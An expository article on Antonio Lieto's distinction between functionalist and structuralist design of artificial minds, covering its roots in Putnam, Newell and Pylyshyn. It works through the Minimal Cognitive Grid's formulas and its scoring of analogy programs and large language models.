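# Antonio Lieto's distinction between functionalist and structuralist design of artificial minds

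## What functionalist and structuralist design mean

Antonio Lieto is an Italian cognitive scientist and computer scientist at the University of Salerno. In much of his work, he asks when a program that performs a mental task can help explain how people perform it, a question of method that artificial intelligence (AI) shares with psychology. To address it, he distinguishes between functionalist and structuralist ways of designing such programs in the second chapter of his book *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (2021).

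According to Bianchini (2023), in a review of *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds*, "simulating" the mind can mean reproducing a person's performance on a task or reproducing the processes behind it, and cognitive science adopted only the second sense. As early as 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, contrasted programs that use "non-human techniques" with programs that imitate human thinking. According to Petricca (2021), in an earlier review of the same book, Lieto treats Minsky's contrast as the central issue in the later quarrels between schools of AI, and argues for bringing AI and cognitive science back together.

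Reviewers received the book well. Petricca recommended it to readers who already know one of the two fields. Bianchini singled out its case for AI as a cognitive discipline and its method for rating systems, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, as new. The publisher prints endorsements from five academics, including two professors of cognitive science, Ron Sun and Peter Gärdenfors.

### The two definitions

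Functionalist design means building a system to produce the right outputs, whether or not its inner workings resemble those of a mind or brain. Structuralist design also requires the system's architecture and procedures to match those that scientists attribute to a natural cognitive system. Each such requirement is a structural constraint, a mechanism that people use in a task according to some theory of human cognition. A model may or may not implement it.

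The puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT illustrates the difference. Each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. A functionalist designer can simply have a computer try all 362,880 ways of assigning the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters. The computer can do this quickly and find the one that works, which is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of both AI and cognitive psychology, modelled the same puzzle under a tight limit on short-term memory. Lieto (2022) recounts in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid* that a solver with so little memory has to fill in the letters in an order where each value follows with certainty from the earlier ones. Two 5s make 10, so T is 0. In the column where O plus E gives O, E can only be 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. Next, R is 7 and A is 4. The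 solver never has to remember a list of alternatives or undo a wrong guess, and human solvers go through the letters in roughly the same order.

Both programs print the same answer. The second has a memory limit that the task does not require, included because human memory is limited. Lieto says the usual shorthand for structural systems is "function + constraints".

He sees two reasons to accept the extra burden. Copying human methods may help with tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as commonsense reasoning. It also lets researchers use the program to test a theory of the mind, a use based on an argument about explanation that goes back to Newell and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), which Lieto co-wrote, adds two limits. The distinction covers only mental functions that a computer can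 carry out, and structural similarity alone does not show that a system has cognition.

### Putnam's functionalism and Lieto's use of the word

Lieto took the term "functionalist" from the philosophy of mind, where functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains, a state counts as pain because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Bodily injury tends to cause the state, which tends in turn to cause distress, wincing and a desire for it to stop.

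The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the idea precise using the Turing machine, an idealised computer. A table of instructions specifies the machine completely. Each line has the form "if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>". In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) used a version in which the table gives probabilities for the next state and the output. The states are defined only by their place in the table. He argued that defining mental states this way suits psychology better than identifying them with brain states, because an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, but one physical-chemical state is very unlikely to underlie hunger in both.

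Lieto and his co-authors trace functionalism to Putnam's 1960 paper "Minds and Machines". According to the essay *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), that paper offered only an analogy between the states of Turing machines and those of minds, and Putnam and others later turned the analogy into a theory.

According to Lieto, AI researchers drew a design approach from this philosophy. If the role of a mental state matters and its material does not, a program can model a mental faculty by being functionally equivalent to it. The more radical version of this approach, which Lieto criticizes, holds that weak equivalence is enough for explanation, meaning that two systems need only give the same outputs for the same inputs.

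Putnam's own theory requires more than matching inputs and outputs. Take two devices that read a string of 0s and 1s and report, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The first has two internal states and switches between them at every 1. The second counts the 1s around a cycle of four positions and reports "odd" at positions one and three. No test of inputs and outputs could tell the devices apart, but their machine tables differ. If some mental state were identical with one of the four positions, only the second device could be in it.

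Anyone who treats the two devices as equivalent because their reports agree is closer to behaviourism, the older view that mental states are dispositions to behave. Putnam rejected that view but accepted behaviour as evidence. He wrote that when two systems behave alike, we have some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Still, Block allows in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalism can be seen as a new form of behaviourism, with other mental states added to the inputs and outputs.

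Lieto's wording has shifted. In 2022 Lieto described weak equivalence as a match in functional organisation as well as in inputs and outputs, a standard that would already distinguish the two devices. Da Pelo and colleagues describe the radical position as resting on input-output equivalence alone. The second description is the better target for criticism because it leaves out the inner workings altogether.

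A structuralist designer has good reason to agree with Putnam. A program running on silicon can share a mechanism with a human mind only if we describe the mechanism by its organisation and leave out what it is made of. Structuralist design at the psychological level therefore assumes something very like functionalism. The closest philosophical view is psychofunctionalism, the variety that uses experimental psychology to identify the roles that define mental states. The two senses of "functionalism" therefore need to be distinguished, and Donvito and Lieto (2026) do so in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* when they remark that "functionally and structurally designed models" is the better phrase.

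### Sorting actual systems

Donvito and Lieto illustrate functionalist design with a comparison from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An airplane flies, but by mechanisms "entirely different" from a bird's, so its design does not explain how birds fly. How similar two mechanisms are depends on which parts one compares and how closely, and this comparison works better for propulsion than for lift. Airplanes use engines instead of flapping their wings, but an airplane's wings and a gliding bird's wings both produce lift by pushing air downwards.

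Lieto and his co-authors consider most current AI functionalist, like the airplane. Their standard examples are IBM Watson, a question-answering system, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. IBM marketed Watson as "cognitive computing", which Lieto thinks is misleading because its makers did not model how people retrieve and combine what they know. In their 2026 papers, he and his co-authors add large language models (LLMs), including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 among others. An LLM is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and usually undergoes further training to make it useful. This training does not require the network to handle language the way a person does.

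Cognitive architectures are on the other side. Each is a program that implements a general theory of how the parts of the mind work together. The two that Lieto discusses at length are Soar and ACT-R. Soar represents a problem as a space of possible states and moves through it step by step, while ACT-R relies on rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Researchers use both to build models of particular tasks, and the architecture's underlying theory limits what every such model can do.

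In Lieto's account, both neural networks and rule-based programs can be functionalist or structuralist, and his book has separate sections on functional and structural systems of each type. Most neural networks today learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. This requires error information to travel backwards through the network, and critics since Francis Crick in 1989 have doubted that brains do anything similar. Choosing backpropagation because it works is therefore a functional choice. Spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as neurons do, are closer to structuralist design.

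The same holds for symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit statements and rules. Classical logic matches everyday reasoning poorly, so researchers have devised more flexible logics. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. In non-monotonic logic, a reasoner can withdraw a conclusion. For example, it might conclude that Tweety flies after learning that Tweety is a bird, then retract this after learning that Tweety is a penguin. These systems reach conclusions that look more human, but Donvito and Lieto see no evidence that people reach them by the same steps, and in many cases see evidence that they don't.

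### Kind or degree

Lieto does not think functionalist and structuralist design can be two separate categories, because the structuralist one would be empty if it admitted only perfect copies. In 1945 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same ...". Lieto and his co-authors call this the Wiener paradox and read it as a warning about a regress. A designer who wants more resemblance adds constraints from psychology, then from the wiring of the brain, then from the chemistry of cells, and would reach a replica only at the level of microscopic physics.

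Rosenblueth and Wiener also doubted replicas because, they argued, people cannot grasp any substantial part of the universe without abstraction, and science can understand it only through imperfect, partial models (passages from the same paper, quoted in Podnieks 2018, *Philosophy of Modeling*). A second cat would be as hard to understand as the first. On their view, models are useful because they simplify, so a structuralist designer who somehow reached the end of the regress would have gained little.

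Lieto treats the two designs as opposite ends of a continuum, with purely functional systems at one end and unattainable replicas of natural systems at the other. Proxy models lie between them and share some mechanisms with the natural system they model.

A single system can also combine functionalist and structuralist design. Lieto discusses an experiment from 2000 in which Zelenin and colleagues replaced a nerve pathway in lampreys, eel-like fish, with an electromechanical device. The device picked up the activity of the neurons that feed the pathway and produced the stabilising movements that the researchers expected of the living tissue. The fish kept their balance about as well as intact ones. The device matched only the pathway's inputs and outputs, so its design was entirely functional. The rest of the system was the lamprey itself, which is very close to Rosenblueth and Wiener's second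 option.

Lieto holds that the level of abstraction is irrelevant to cognitive plausibility, the degree to which a system works the way scientists think human cognition works. This does not quite fit the picture of one line running from pure function to a cat. If moving towards physics always meant moving towards structure, a model of neurons would always rank above a model of reasoning steps. Bianchini calls Lieto's position controversial, since some researchers regard the symbolic level as the right one for modelling the mind and others the neural level. Newell and Simon's program for the DONALD puzzle illustrates the position. It has no structural content as a model of brain tissue, but it has a good deal as a model of how a person with limited memory works through a problem.

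There seem, then, to be several scales, one for each level at which a theory describes the mind. When Donvito and Lieto rate programs that handle analogies, for example, they list the mechanisms that psychological theories propose and check which ones each program implements. A program at the top of this scale would have every mechanism on the list. Someone could build such a program, though it would still be nothing like a replica of a person.

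Functionalist and structuralist designs still differ in kind in their aim and source. A structuralist takes a mechanism from a theory of cognition in order to model it, while a functionalist chooses a mechanism because it works. This distinction can be applied to each component separately. Resemblance is a matter of degree and does not always match the designer's intentions. A structuralist may faithfully implement a theory that later proves false, and an engineer with no interest in psychology may arrive at a method that people also use.

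Lieto has assessed systems both by their design assumptions and by their actual mechanisms. In 2022 Lieto presented his rating method as a way to detect the explicit design assumptions behind a system. Four years later Donvito and Lieto scored each program on the mechanisms it implements, whether or not its designers had the theory in mind. They also write that the internal mechanisms of Watson, AlphaGo and LLMs are "completely different" from ours. The history of those systems shows that their makers did not set out to copy human cognition, but only a study of the finished systems can settle how different their mechanisms are from ours.

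## Newell, Pylyshyn and the argument that only constrained models explain

Lieto bases his view of explanation on Newell's idea that a running program can be a theory of how a person thinks. He adds Pylyshyn's standard that such a program should reach its answers by the same procedure as the person.

### Newell's programs as theories of thinking

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed explaining a piece of problem solving by writing a program of simple, unambiguous operations that generates it. They stressed that they were not comparing computers with brains. In their view, a program describes behaviour the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit.

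Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in the book's order, let it reuse each theorem it had proved, and it proved 38. When they erased its earlier results and presented a later theorem alone, it failed, but with a single earlier theorem as a hint it found a proof in fifteen minutes. People also depend on hints and on the order of problems, and Newell and colleagues counted this similarity as evidence that the program worked somewhat as people do.

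A later program, the General Problem Solver, allowed a closer comparison. It compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the operation does not yet apply, making it apply becomes a subgoal. Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud while solving the same kind of problem, and compared the transcripts with the program's record of its own steps. Pylyshyn's chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) describes how they analysed such transcripts. They drew a graph of the person's successive states of knowledge and looked for the smallest set of operations that would account for most of the moves. Pylyshyn warns that people skip steps when they talk and sometimes make up reasons afterwards, so a gap in the transcript does not prove that the mind took no step there.

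In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) doubted that psychology was making cumulative progress. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions, such as serial versus parallel processing, that they never seemed to settle. He thought this was partly because one person can do the same task by different methods, so his first rule for experimenters was "Know the method your subject is using". To work out the method, experimenters would need to know the person's goals, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of the person's mental machinery.

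One remedy Newell proposed was a single program for many tasks. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that this led him to Soar, which he presented as a unified theory of cognition. A programmer who models only subtraction can adjust every part to fit the data on subtraction. If the same memory and learning mechanism must also work for chess and reading, the programmer has much less room to adjust them.

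In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell also sorted human action by time scale. Neurons and small neural circuits work in milliseconds. Elementary acts of thought take from about a tenth of a second to ten seconds, while reasoned tasks take minutes or hours. Newell expected the mind's fixed machinery to be most visible in the middle range. Over longer periods, behaviour depends mainly on what people want and know, so a model that matches only the result of an hour's work reveals little about the machinery.

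In 2003, John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, and Christian Lebiere drew on Newell's requirements for a theory of the whole mind to propose the "Newell test". Its twelve criteria include learning, natural language, real-time performance and realisation in the brain. Lieto considers the test subjective, as he does the Turing test, and offers his own rating method as an alternative.

Lieto keeps this tradition's use of programs as experiments. A researcher starts with a hypothesis about the mechanism behind some behaviour, builds a system that implements it, and compares the system with the natural one under the same conditions. If the two behave alike, the mechanism can produce the behaviour, and if they don't, the researcher may reject the hypothesis. This test only works if the system implements a hypothesis about the natural mechanism.

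### Pylyshyn's test of procedure

Pylyshyn argues in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) that simulating intelligent functions is not enough to explain human intelligence. He imagines a sealed box that sends single and double electrical spikes. The single spike nearly always follows the double one, but the order reverses after one particular signal. A program that reproduces this pattern would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing about the box. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, where a single spike is *e*, a double spike is *i* and the special signal is *c*. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", and it would disappear if the box sent German.

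Weakly equivalent systems match only in their inputs and outputs, while strongly equivalent systems also use the same procedure to produce those outputs. Whether two procedures are the same depends on what counts as a single step, so Pylyshyn also needed the concept of a functional architecture, which consists of the basic operations a system can perform without breaking them into smaller mental or computational steps, together with resources such as its memory.

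Looking up a name in a table shows why the architecture matters. On a machine that can fetch an item directly by its name, certain methods take about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, which has to move along a tape, can imitate the same method and give the same answers, so the two machines are weakly equivalent. But Pylyshyn calculates that the Turing machine's number of steps grows with the square of the number of items stored.

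Psychologists can look for such patterns in people by measuring reaction times. If more steps take more time, how reaction times vary between problems is evidence about the procedure. The total time isn't evidence about the procedure because it depends on the speed of the hardware. A program has to need more steps on the problems where people need more time. It would not help for the program to calculate a human-like reaction time and print it next to the answer.

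Reaction times can be misleading evidence about an algorithm, since a computer may respond slowly only because a disk arm has farther to travel. People who imagine a map take longer to shift their attention between distant places than between near ones, and many researchers concluded that mental images have spatial extent. Pylyshyn suspected that people were instead reproducing what they knew about looking across a real map. He tested this by changing people's beliefs or the task. If the pattern of reaction times changes in a way that follows logically from the new beliefs, it reflects knowledge rather than cognitive architecture.

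Da Pelo and colleagues quote a 1979 remark by Pylyshyn in favor of constraints. He said that a model with no restrictions is just the functionalism of the Turing machine, while one with every possible restriction reproduces a whole human being. A Turing machine can carry out any computation, so saying that such a machine could think rules out very few theories of how people think. Requiring a model to have a small short-term memory or a fixed set of operations rules out many more.

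Newell and Pylyshyn were both functionalists about the mind in the philosophical sense, and neither required models to be biologically realistic. In *Computational models and empirical constraints*, Pylyshyn (1978) wrote that psychologists should treat computational models as quite independent of neurophysiology. Lieto follows them in requiring a match in procedure and architecture but not in biological material.

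In the same article, though, Pylyshyn called the difference between AI and the simulation of human thought "little more than a difference in style of research". He also considered experimental checks on a program's procedure weak compared with asking whether the program can do the task, how much it covers and how easily it can be extended. By 1984 he was more hopeful about using reaction times as a check. Even so, his work is an awkward precedent for a sharp division between building minds and explaining them.

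### The argument about explanation

Lieto's argument has three premises:

1. A simulation explains how a natural system does something only if its operations correspond to that system's operations at a stated level of description.
2. Many different mechanisms can yield the same outputs.
3. If engineers design a system only for performance, its design gives no reason to expect that it shares mechanisms with the natural system.

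The success of such a system therefore does not explain human performance. Lieto and his co-authors use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine works as people do because it performs at a human level, and then explaining its output with the theory that explains human output.

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) calls nearly the same mistake the "alignment as explanation" fallacy. A digital clock and a mechanical clock show the same time, but you would not learn how one keeps time by studying the other. Lin allows that a close match between a language model and human data is some evidence of a shared mechanism. This is consistent with the argument, which concludes only that matching outputs do not establish a shared mechanism.

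### Explanations that need no shared mechanism

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best reason to doubt that a model must always match the mind's operations to explain it. His *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels of description. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that suits its task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out.

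Marr's example was a cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer pays for them together or in two piles. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition meets these conditions. This explanation applies equally to a mechanical till, an electronic one and a shopkeeper with a pencil, though the three may not share a single step.

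Lieto can accept this, because his premise concerns *how* a system does something, but accepting it limits what he can conclude. The argument supports his 2022 claim that Watson and AlphaGo do not explain how humans solve the same problems, but not Donvito and Lieto's broader claim that functionally designed systems do not have "any kind of explanatory role" with respect to their natural counterparts. A system that works nothing like a person can still help show what a task demands. It can also refute a claim that the task requires a particular ability by doing the task without it.

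### How far behaviour can narrow the candidates

Many mechanisms can give the same answers, but far fewer also give the same errors, delays and intermediate steps. A child who writes 52 − 38 = 26 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and will make the same mistake in other sums. In the late 1970s, researchers built a detailed model of children's subtraction, called BUGGY, from such errors alone. As a model of the child, a calculator matches the right answers but predicts none of the wrong ones. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, treats errors, relative complexity and intermediate states as kinds of evidence for strong equivalence.

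In 1978 John Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not decide between models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replied that psychology is no worse off here than physics. With enough changes to the laws of nature, one could make a flat Earth fit every observation so far. Scientists reject such theories because they want general laws that do not need revising after every new observation. He added that a model has to produce a person's answers, while reaction times and spoken comments are evidence about how the person arrived at them.

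That reply assumes that the brain takes roughly the same time to perform a given basic mental step whenever it occurs. Otherwise, researchers could not use reaction times to count steps. Pylyshyn admitted that this assumption might turn out to be false. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that the evidence cannot determine which computational model is correct unless each kind of computational state corresponds to a kind of brain state, so research on mental procedures must be done together with research on the brain. This seems too strict as a rule for every study, since errors and spoken comments can eliminate a model without any brain data, but it is a fair warning about the models that remain.

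Newell and his colleagues had already faced the objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They answered that a mechanism's success is strong evidence when nobody has specified another mechanism that could do the same job. The only alternative they knew was exhaustive search, which they thought would take hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. By 1960 this answer no longer held, because the logician Hao Wang had programmed a systematic method that proved all the *Principia*'s theorems in this branch of logic within minutes.

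The premise that many mechanisms yield the same outputs is secure when only answers are compared, but it weakens as a model matches more kinds of behaviour. Lieto accepts part of this and includes errors and response times in his rating method. He also notes that a system could match people on both measures without being a structural model.

### Design and mechanism

The Logic Theorist is also a problem for the premise about design. Its makers built it to prove theorems, not to fit data on people, and they chose its elementary operations partly for convenience. They nevertheless presented it as a theory of human thinking, convinced that a workable program would have to use many of the processes people use. If there are only a few practical ways to do a task, engineers who care only about performance may arrive at the one people use.

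Training makes this possibility more important. A neural network's designers choose its layout, the data and the measure of error, but the training procedure sets the connections, so nobody designs the resulting mechanism. In 2018, for example, two research groups trained networks to keep track of their position while moving. Some units came to respond at points in a regular hexagonal grid, like the grid cells in the brains of rats. In 2022 Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that such units appeared only when researchers combined the navigation task with other particular choices, including how the network had to report its position.

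A designer's indifference to psychology is therefore a reason not to assume a human-like mechanism, but it is not evidence that one is absent.

Lieto and his co-authors do not always distinguish a system's origin from its mechanisms. Da Pelo and colleagues, scoring a language model called Centaur, note that it behaves as if it plans ahead by combining the probabilities of an action's results with the values of those results. They give it no credit for the planning mechanism, because it has no explicit representation of those probabilities and the behaviour merely "emerges" as the network runs. But emergence describes how a behaviour came about, and the network might still encode the probabilities in a form that its designers never specified.

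### Implants that restore a function

Bionic systems, which connect living tissue to artificial devices, are the hardest test of Lieto's argument because an implant can replace part of a natural system as well as imitate it. The device in the lamprey experiment did so successfully, but Lieto denies that its inner workings explain how the lost tissue worked. In his account, the experiment supported a hypothesis about how the pathway's inputs relate to its outputs but did not establish the mechanism that produces this relation.

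He compares it with a 2003 experiment by Carmena and colleagues, who implanted electrodes in the brains of two monkeys. The monkeys used a pole to move a cursor to a target, while a simple linear model learned to predict their hand movements and grip from their brain activity. The researchers then let the model's predictions control the cursor in place of the pole. The monkeys' performance fell at once, then improved with practice, but never returned to its earlier level. The link between the firing of neurons and the direction of movement also weakened, then partly recovered. The researchers proposed that the monkeys' brains had gradually built a representation of the new device.

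The linear model put the rest of the brain in a new situation, and the brain's response suggested a hypothesis about how it controls movement. Lieto calls this an indirect explanatory role. The hypothesis concerns the living tissue connected to the device, and the model explains nothing about the biological route from brain to hand that the device replaced.

The monkeys' learning also shows why restoring a function proves little. The philosopher Carl Craver pointed out that a prosthesis can serve its purpose without having the same inputs and outputs as the original part, let alone the same mechanism. An animal can make up for the difference by learning to use an imperfect device. If the lampreys did this, their steady swimming is weaker evidence even for the hypothesis about inputs and outputs.

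Lieto judges that the lamprey experiment has more explanatory potential than the monkey experiment because it tested a hypothesis by comparing the altered fish with intact ones. The monkey experiment made no such comparison, but it produced a more informative, though tentative, hypothesis about a biological mechanism.

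## How the Minimal Cognitive Grid scores a system

Lieto compared the lamprey and monkey experiments using the Minimal Cognitive Grid, his method for rating cognitive plausibility on three dimensions. The functional/structural ratio compares the parts of a system that only perform a function with the parts that copy a natural mechanism, and a lower ratio is better. Generality is the range of tasks the system can perform. Performance match is how closely its results, errors and response times resemble those of the natural system.

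In 2022 Lieto applied the Grid qualitatively, noting for example that the lamprey device had no use beyond the pathway it replaced and that nobody had reported on its failures. Donvito and Lieto later turned the three dimensions into formulas and used them to rank programs that handle analogies and metaphors.

### From seven dimensions to three

The Grid condenses a scheme by the roboticist Barbara Webb. *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (Webb, 2001) lists seven ways in which models of living systems differ: relevance to a biological question, the level of the model's basic units, generality, abstraction (how much detail the model omits), structural accuracy, match in behaviour, and the medium used to build the model.

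Lieto thought this scheme too intuitive for comparing systems precisely. He merged relevance and structural accuracy into the functional/structural ratio because he thought they overlapped considerably. He kept generality and performance match, and added errors and response times to the latter. He also mistakenly objected that Webb's "medium" covers only the bodies of robots. Webb's examples include computer programs, chips that imitate the electrical behaviour of neurons, and a robot fitted with real moth antennae.

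Webb separated relevance from accuracy because many mathematical models of evolution answer biological questions without using accurate mechanisms. The Grid does not score that kind of usefulness. Webb and Lieto also define generality differently. She counts the natural systems that a model represents, so a model must represent at least one to be general. Lieto counts the tasks that a system can perform by any mechanism, so an LLM is highly general by his measure even if it represents no natural system.

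Webb held that no single position on her dimensions is correct, and asked only that modellers state and defend theirs. But Lieto needs a best position because he wants to predict which systems can explain something.

### The formulas

A rater first draws up a list of structural constraints from theories of the ability in question and gives each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The structural score S is the total weight of the constraints that the system implements. There are no half marks. The functional score is whatever remains, 1 − S. Da Pelo and colleagues describe this remainder as functions that the system reproduces without the theory's mechanism, but a system that does not perform the function at all gets the same mark. The ratio is then:

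ratio = (1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero when S is 0. Because a low ratio is good and the other scores run the opposite way, Donvito and Lieto invert the ratio, call the result I, and normalise it to a scale from 0 to 1 by computing I / (1 + I). A little algebra shows what this does:

I = (S + 0.01) / (1 − S)

I / (1 + I) = (S + 0.01) / (1 − S + S + 0.01) = (S + 0.01) / 1.01

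The normalised ratio is therefore S with a small offset, as Donvito and Lieto acknowledge. An S of 0.1 becomes 0.109 and an S of 0.6 becomes 0.604, which they report as 0.606 because they rounded the ratio first. A system that met every constraint would have a ratio of 0, which has no inverse, although the simplified formula correctly gives it a score of 1.

Donvito and Lieto score generality across five domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing, language, and sensory and motor abilities. A system gets 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. The average of the first four domains makes up half of the generality score, and the sensory and motor mark makes up the other half, because they accept the view that thinking is rooted in perception and action. They also report an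 alternative measure that weights the five domains equally.

Performance match is a weighted average of up to three scores:

- Accuracy is 1 / (1 + |Δ|), where Δ is the gap between the system's accuracy and that of people, as a fraction.
- Errors count as 1 if they resemble human errors and 0 if they do not.
- Response time is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the gap between the system's time and the human time, divided by the human time.

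The time score is the weakest of these because it compares total times, which depend on hardware speed, as Pylyshyn pointed out. If people need ten seconds, a program that answers instantly gets 0.5 and one that takes a hundred seconds gets 0.1, even if both go through the same steps.

The overall score is half the normalised ratio plus a quarter each of generality and performance match. The ratio, which reflects structure, has the largest weight because, in Lieto's view, a model explains how people do something only through the mechanisms it shares with them.

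### Two theories and six constraints

Donvito and Lieto took their constraints from two theories. The first is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 and which treats an analogy as a match between systems of relations. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, illustrate it with two scenes. Water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater, and heat flows along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube.

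To understand the analogy, a person pairs the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the water with the heat and the pipe with the bar. Each item can have only one partner, a constraint called one-to-one mapping. A second constraint, parallel connectivity, requires a person who matches "the pressure in the beaker is greater than in the vial" with "the coffee is hotter than the ice cube" to also match the items these statements compare, in the same order.

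Systematicity is a preference for connected relations over isolated facts. The beaker is also wider than the vial, but the analogy leaves this fact out because it plays no part in the causal explanation. The analogy also omits the tempting match between water and coffee, which are both liquids. The fourth constraint, inferential projection, lets the reasoner use one case to infer something new about the other. A learner who knows why the water flows can infer that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

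Psychological evidence supports the theory. Falkenhainer and colleagues cite studies in which adults judged analogies sounder when the two sides shared a system of relations. They also cite one in which eight-year-olds did better at difficult mappings when the familiar side had such a system, but five-year-olds did not. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) report that one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold across a surprisingly broad range of mental processes.

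Gentner treats metaphor as a kind of analogy, but the categorization theory, associated with the psychologist Sam Glucksberg, treats it as a way of putting things in categories. On this theory, someone who hears "my lawyer is a shark" forms a category on the spot, perhaps vicious, aggressive beings, and puts the lawyer in it. This gives the constraint of categorization. The listener also transfers only the relevant properties, such as aggression but not gills, which gives the constraint of property selection.

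### Scoring four systems

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) takes two descriptions in logical notation, builds every consistent mapping between them and scores each one. CogSketch turns line drawings into such descriptions and uses SME to compare them. METCL, which Lieto and colleagues published in 2025, generates metaphors by combining the typical properties of two concepts. The fourth entry is LLMs as a group.

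| Constraint | Weight | SME and CogSketch | METCL | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel connectivity | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Systematicity | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferential projection | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Categorization | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Property selection | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Structural score S | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The LLMs' score works out as follows:

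1. They get credit only for inferential projection, so S = 0.1.
2. The ratio is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.9 / 0.11 = 8.18.
3. The normalised ratio is 0.11 / 1.01 = 0.109.
4. They get full marks in the four cognitive domains and none for sensory and motor abilities, so generality is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.500.
5. Performance match is the average of nine test results, 0.578.
6. The total is 0.5 × 0.109 + 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.25 × 0.578 = 0.324.

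The same calculation gives the other totals:

| System | Normalised ratio | Generality | Performance match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| LLMs | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

The performance match of 0.923 comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the image that completes a grid. *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Lovett, Forbus and Usher, 2010) presents a program that uses SME to compare the images in each row and describe how they change. It then picks the answer that makes the bottom row change like the rows above. It solved 44 of 48 problems, and the four it missed were among the six that people find hardest.

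Donvito and Lieto converted this result to 91.7% on the full test. The median in the best-performing human group was 73.3%, so accuracy scores 1 / 1.183 = 0.845. Human-like errors score 1, and the average of the two is 0.923. SME cannot read images and scores 0 for visual processing, but it gets the same mark as CogSketch.

The LLMs' nine results come from different models, so the total of 0.324 doesn't describe any single system. Llama was tested on a text version of Raven's test, one GPT model on continuing strings of letters by analogy, another on choosing analogous stories, and Flan-T5 and ChatGPT on a second story test. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). Donvito and Lieto found no systematic tests of newer models, such as GPT-5.2, on these tasks.

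### Are the structural marks fair?

SME was likely to score well because Falkenhainer and colleagues, including Gentner herself, built it to explore her theory, which supplies four of the six constraints and 0.6 of the weight. Its structural score is evidence that the programmers built what they intended, but not that people reason this way.

Donvito and Lieto tested every system against both theories to avoid favouring one, but the theories disagree about metaphor. If categorization theory is right, a perfect model of how people understand metaphors could score only 0.4 on structure, while SME would get 0.6 for implementing the wrong account. Scoring analogy and metaphor separately, each against its best-supported theory, would avoid this problem.

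Some marks also contradict the reasons given for them. Donvito and Lieto write that LLMs "do not implement inferential projection" as structure-mapping theory defines it, but give them the point because their behaviour is equivalent. Under the study's own rule, a system earns a point only if it implements the mechanism. Without this point, the LLMs' S would be 0 and their total about 0.27. Donvito and Lieto also conclude that METCL satisfies inferential projection, but their table of scores gives it 0. With that point, its total would rise to about 0.46. Correcting both inconsistencies would widen METCL's lead over the LLMs.

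A more serious difficulty is that a yes/no mark has no value for "unknown". Donvito and Lieto give LLMs a provisional 0 for systematicity, though they call the question open. One research team found that GPT-3 was sensitive to deeper relations in stories, as people are, but others criticised the team's methods. If LLMs turned out to have systematicity, S would rise to 0.4 and their total to about 0.47, above METCL's 0.413. Donvito and Lieto also describe the evidence on categorization as unresolved, and categorization has the same weight as systematicity, 0.3.

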